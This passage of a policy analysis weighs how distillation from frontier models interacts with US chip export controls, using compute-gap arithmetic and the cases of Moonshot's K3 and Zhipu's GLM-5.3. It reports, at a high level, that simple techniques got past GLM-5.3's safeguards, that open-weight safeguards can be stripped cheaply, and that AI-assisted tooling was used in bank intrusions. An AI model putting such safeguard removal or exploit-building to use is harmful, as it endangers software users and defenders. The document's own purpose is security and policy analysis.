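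The rule had some quick effects. Yam News cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of those five countries, and that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Business Times put the rental price of a B300, a type of Blackwell chip, at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year.

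The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* may prove right, but by early December the U.S. rule was barely two weeks old, and Chinese companies could still apply for licences, find suppliers that ignore it or buy more Chinese chips.

### Which chips an API can replace

A laboratory that queries Claude doesn't have to generate the answers on its own chips. It may also avoid some failed experiments, because a frontier model's answers show what is possible and what a good result looks like.

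AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on the final training runs of released models with their total R&D spending on compute.

| Company | R&D spending on compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
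| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If a rival could copy OpenAI's results and pay only for the final runs, it would need about a tenth of OpenAI's budget, and a tenfold gap in compute would not matter. A company doing this successfully should have a high share in the last column. MiniMax's share is twice OpenAI's, but much of the difference comes from its video generator, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the figures don't show that copying has replaced much experimentation. They also predate most of the traffic Anthropic counted in 2026.

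Copying may save less computing power than hoped because a teacher model's answers don't show how its developer trained it. A laboratory can see that Claude recovers well from a failed test, but it still has to find out which data mixture and RL settings will make its own model do the same.

API access doesn't replace pretraining or a student's own attempts in RL. Nor can it take over the work of serving customers, except where a company forwards their requests to someone else's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did. K3 uses about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If its users needed 100 billion output tokens a day, then with H100s at a tenth of their maximum speed Moonshot would need

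$$\frac{(10^{11}) \times (2.1 \times 10^{11})}{(9.9 \times 10^{13}) \times 86{,}400} \approx 2{,}400\ \text{chips}$$

running day and night, over three times the new limit for a foreign data centre. Training ends when the model is finished, but this cost grows with every new customer.

### A tenfold gap and a threefold gain

A simple model shows how much of a compute gap distillation could close. Let the leader have compute $C_L$ and gain a factor $d_L$ from distillation, and let the follower have $C_F$ and $d_F$. The remaining gap in effective compute is

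$$G = \frac{C_L}{C_F} \times \frac{d_L}{d_F}$$

Epoch AI uses a tenfold gap in computing power as its standard case. It estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation improves broad ability as much as several times more computing power would. The table starts from the same gap and varies the two gains.

| Follower's gain | Leader's gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 (none) | 10 |
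| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 13.3 |

If only the follower gains threefold from distillation, a tenfold gap shrinks to about 3.3. If both sides gain threefold, the gap stays at ten. The leader may gain more, since it can learn from its own models' weights, full reasoning and unreleased versions. But only the follower can learn from a model better than any it could make itself. Nobody has measured how much of the gain goes only to the follower, which matters as much as the gain's total size.

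For a narrow skill, the follower's gain can be 100 or more. At 100, the formula gives a gap of 0.1, as if the follower had ten times the leader's effective compute. Imitation alone can't produce that lead, because the gain runs out when the student gets close to its teacher. A better reading is that distillation can close the gap on a narrow skill almost completely, even for a laboratory with very few chips.

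The gap can also be expressed in time. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a follower with a gap of $G$ is behind by

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log g}\ \text{years}$$

In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that the United States led by six to nine months but could have led by 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On those figures, distillation may have halved the lead. In this model, halving the delay means reducing the gap to its square root. For a tenfold gap, that takes a one-sided gain of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, which is within Epoch AI's range.

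The match makes Chhabra's estimate plausible but doesn't confirm it, since he gave no method and Anthropic was arguing for tighter chip controls. His spoken figures may also be imprecise. He said Anthropic was closing accounts "on the order of millions" a week, but the company's October post mentioned only tens of thousands of bans.

Chip controls and safeguards against distillation multiply each other's effect. If a follower has a threefold gain from distillation and a remaining gap of 3.3, halving its chips raises the gap to 6.7, and blocking distillation completely raises it to ten. Doing both raises it to 20. Both measures tightened in the same few months, which is one reason to take the reports about Zhipu and Moonshot seriously.

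The model leaves out several factors. Epoch AI points out that a follower also copies ideas from published papers and from researchers who change jobs, though the leader can copy from the follower too. Even a laboratory that knew immediately how to reproduce a new AI model would need perhaps three months to train it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. The leader can also run more copies of the best AI models to speed up its research, which Epoch AI expects to matter more within a few years.

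### Three views of chip controls

K3 came within about five points of Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after years of chip controls, while Anthropic was attributing millions of exchanges to Moonshot. Some people take this as evidence that distillation makes the controls largely ineffective. But if The Information is right, Moonshot also developed K3 with large numbers of Nvidia chips outside China, so K3 is at least as clearly evidence of what a laboratory could do because the controls did not yet cover rented chips. A fairer test would be a model from a laboratory that had frontier models' outputs but not the chips. The delays reported in November suggest that Zhipu and Moonshot don't expect to do well in that position.

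Anthropic argues, by contrast, that distillation makes chip controls more important. In its February 2026 statement, it said that people who don't know about the distillation will wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. It added that distilling a model at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls also limit distillation.

The first of these arguments is sound if distillation contributed a lot to that progress. The second depends on the stage of training. SFT on a very large set of answers takes less than a day on 750 chips, and no export control will prevent that. But a competitive model also needs a strong base model and long RL runs, which take thousands of chips. In the simple model above, halving the follower's chips doubles the gap whether or not the follower distils. Distillation therefore changes how large a gap the controls have to create to have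 a given effect, but it doesn't make the controls pointless or each withheld chip more valuable.

A third, more practical view is that governments should restrict chips rather than text. It follows from Nathan Lambert's point that a forbidden API is far easier to reach than smuggled GPUs. Ten thousand H100s come in 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or over 160 tonnes of equipment that also needs a building and a power supply. A set of 20 billion tokens takes up about 80 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, and recovering the original does not remove any copies.

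Renting makes chip controls harder to enforce, because a laboratory in Beijing can use a chip in Johor without moving it. To enforce the November rule, officials and sellers have to find out who is behind a data centre's customers, and a shell company can hide that much as a reseller hides who is querying Claude. But a customer who wants thousands of chips for months is easier to spot than one who opens a subscription with a virtual card. There are also far fewer customers of that size, so investigators can look at each one closely without inconveniencing millions of others.

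US policy now focuses mostly on controlling hardware. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export classification for AI model weights as part of a broader regulation. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation, and the November rule also formally removed most of it, including the classification.

### Holding a lead and limiting use

Whether distillation undermines chip controls depends on their purpose. If the purpose is to keep American models ahead, a gap of 3.3 is still a lead, and K3 was roughly five months behind on Epoch AI's index. But a lead of a few months is valuable only if someone uses it, for example a company to win customers, or a government to adopt the technology or prepare for its risks. Distillation shortens the lead most in the fields where a rival collects the most answers, so in some skills the lead may be almost gone even if the average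 gap is larger.

Another purpose of chip controls is to limit how widely China can use AI, for example how many agents its companies or armed forces can run at once. Distillation helps less here, because serving each extra user takes computing power however the model was trained. A Chinese laboratory could build a model exactly as capable as Claude and still lack the computing power to serve as many people.

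Distillation helps a little with a shortage of chips, because it can move a skill into a smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about a fifteenth as many operations per token as K3. If it can do one job well, such as sorting fault reports in a factory, the same chips can do that job for about 15 times as many users. Beijing is encouraging this use, according to the Reuters review. But a Chinese company can now make such a model with K3 or GLM as the teacher, so blocking access to Claude would do little to prevent it.

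Controls on chips in China also can't limit the use of Chinese models elsewhere. Anyone can download K3's weights and run them on American chips in an American data centre.

### Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and dangerous skills

The hardest goal for chip controls is keeping a dangerous skill out of reach altogether. An average lead is a poor measure of success here, because one capable model with downloadable weights is enough to make the skill available to everyone.

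Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the clearest example so far. On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Twelve days later, Anthropic's researchers published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reporting that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

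Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls on Chinese companies, so tests by other organizations are useful. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multistage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

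The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in its November report that one can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate suggests that they are still roughly six months behind, but that this lag is not safe. The best closed models of early 2026 were already good enough at hacking to be dangerous, and GLM-5.3 is now about level with them.

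None of this shows that Zhipu got the skill by distillation, because testing what a model can do doesn't show how it learned to do it. Distillation may have contributed, since Anthropic attributes attempts to copy Claude's hacking skills to Zhipu. But hacking also depends on general programming ability, and it suits RL because a program can check whether an attack worked. Zhipu could have made much of this progress with its own training runs.

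Whatever the cause, chip controls did not prevent it, even though Zhipu had been on the Entity List since January 2025. They also can't do much about who uses the skill now. The 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4 would take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which would fit on two servers with eight H100s each. The November rule lets a foreign data centre provide almost 50 times that many chips to Chinese companies without a licence, and a criminal group elsewhere doesn't need one. The committee adds that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute is enough to strip out an open-weight model's safeguards.

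The committee also describes attacks that may already be of this kind. It cites public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The model was not GLM-5.3, and human skill may have mattered more.

Chip controls can at most delay the first open-weight model with a given dangerous skill, by making such a model more expensive to train. Defenders can use the delay to fix software. Once the weights are released, the number of chips in China has almost no effect on who can use the model.

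### Models that outsiders can't query

A company can also gain time by not selling a model, since outsiders can't copy a model through an API if they can't query it. The selected organisations that received Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, before GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar capabilities.

But GLM-5.3 still arrived five months later, even though Zhipu apparently never had Mythos Preview to learn from. Withholding a model prevents others from copying it, but they can still develop the same skill themselves or learn it from a slightly weaker model. Withholding also protects less if the company uses the withheld model to train a cheaper one for the public, because some of the skill passes to the public model, and anyone can then collect that model's answers.

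Withholding costs the company sales, as the earlier comparison of defences showed, and this could eventually weaken the lead it wants to protect, because frontier laboratories pay for much of their computing power with money from customers and investors. In the simple model, if the leader's chip budget fell by a third, a tenfold gap would shrink to 6.7-fold. The gap would shrink by the same amount if the rival alone gained a factor of 1.5 from distillation.

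Restricting access to a model also harms the public. Outside researchers can't test a model they can't use, so they have to rely on the company's account of what it can do. The selected organisations may not include hospitals, small software firms or volunteers who maintain widely used code, although attackers will target them too. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, can also help defenders. If a small firm wants to check its own software but has no access to Mythos, GLM-5.3 may be the best model it can run without restrictions.
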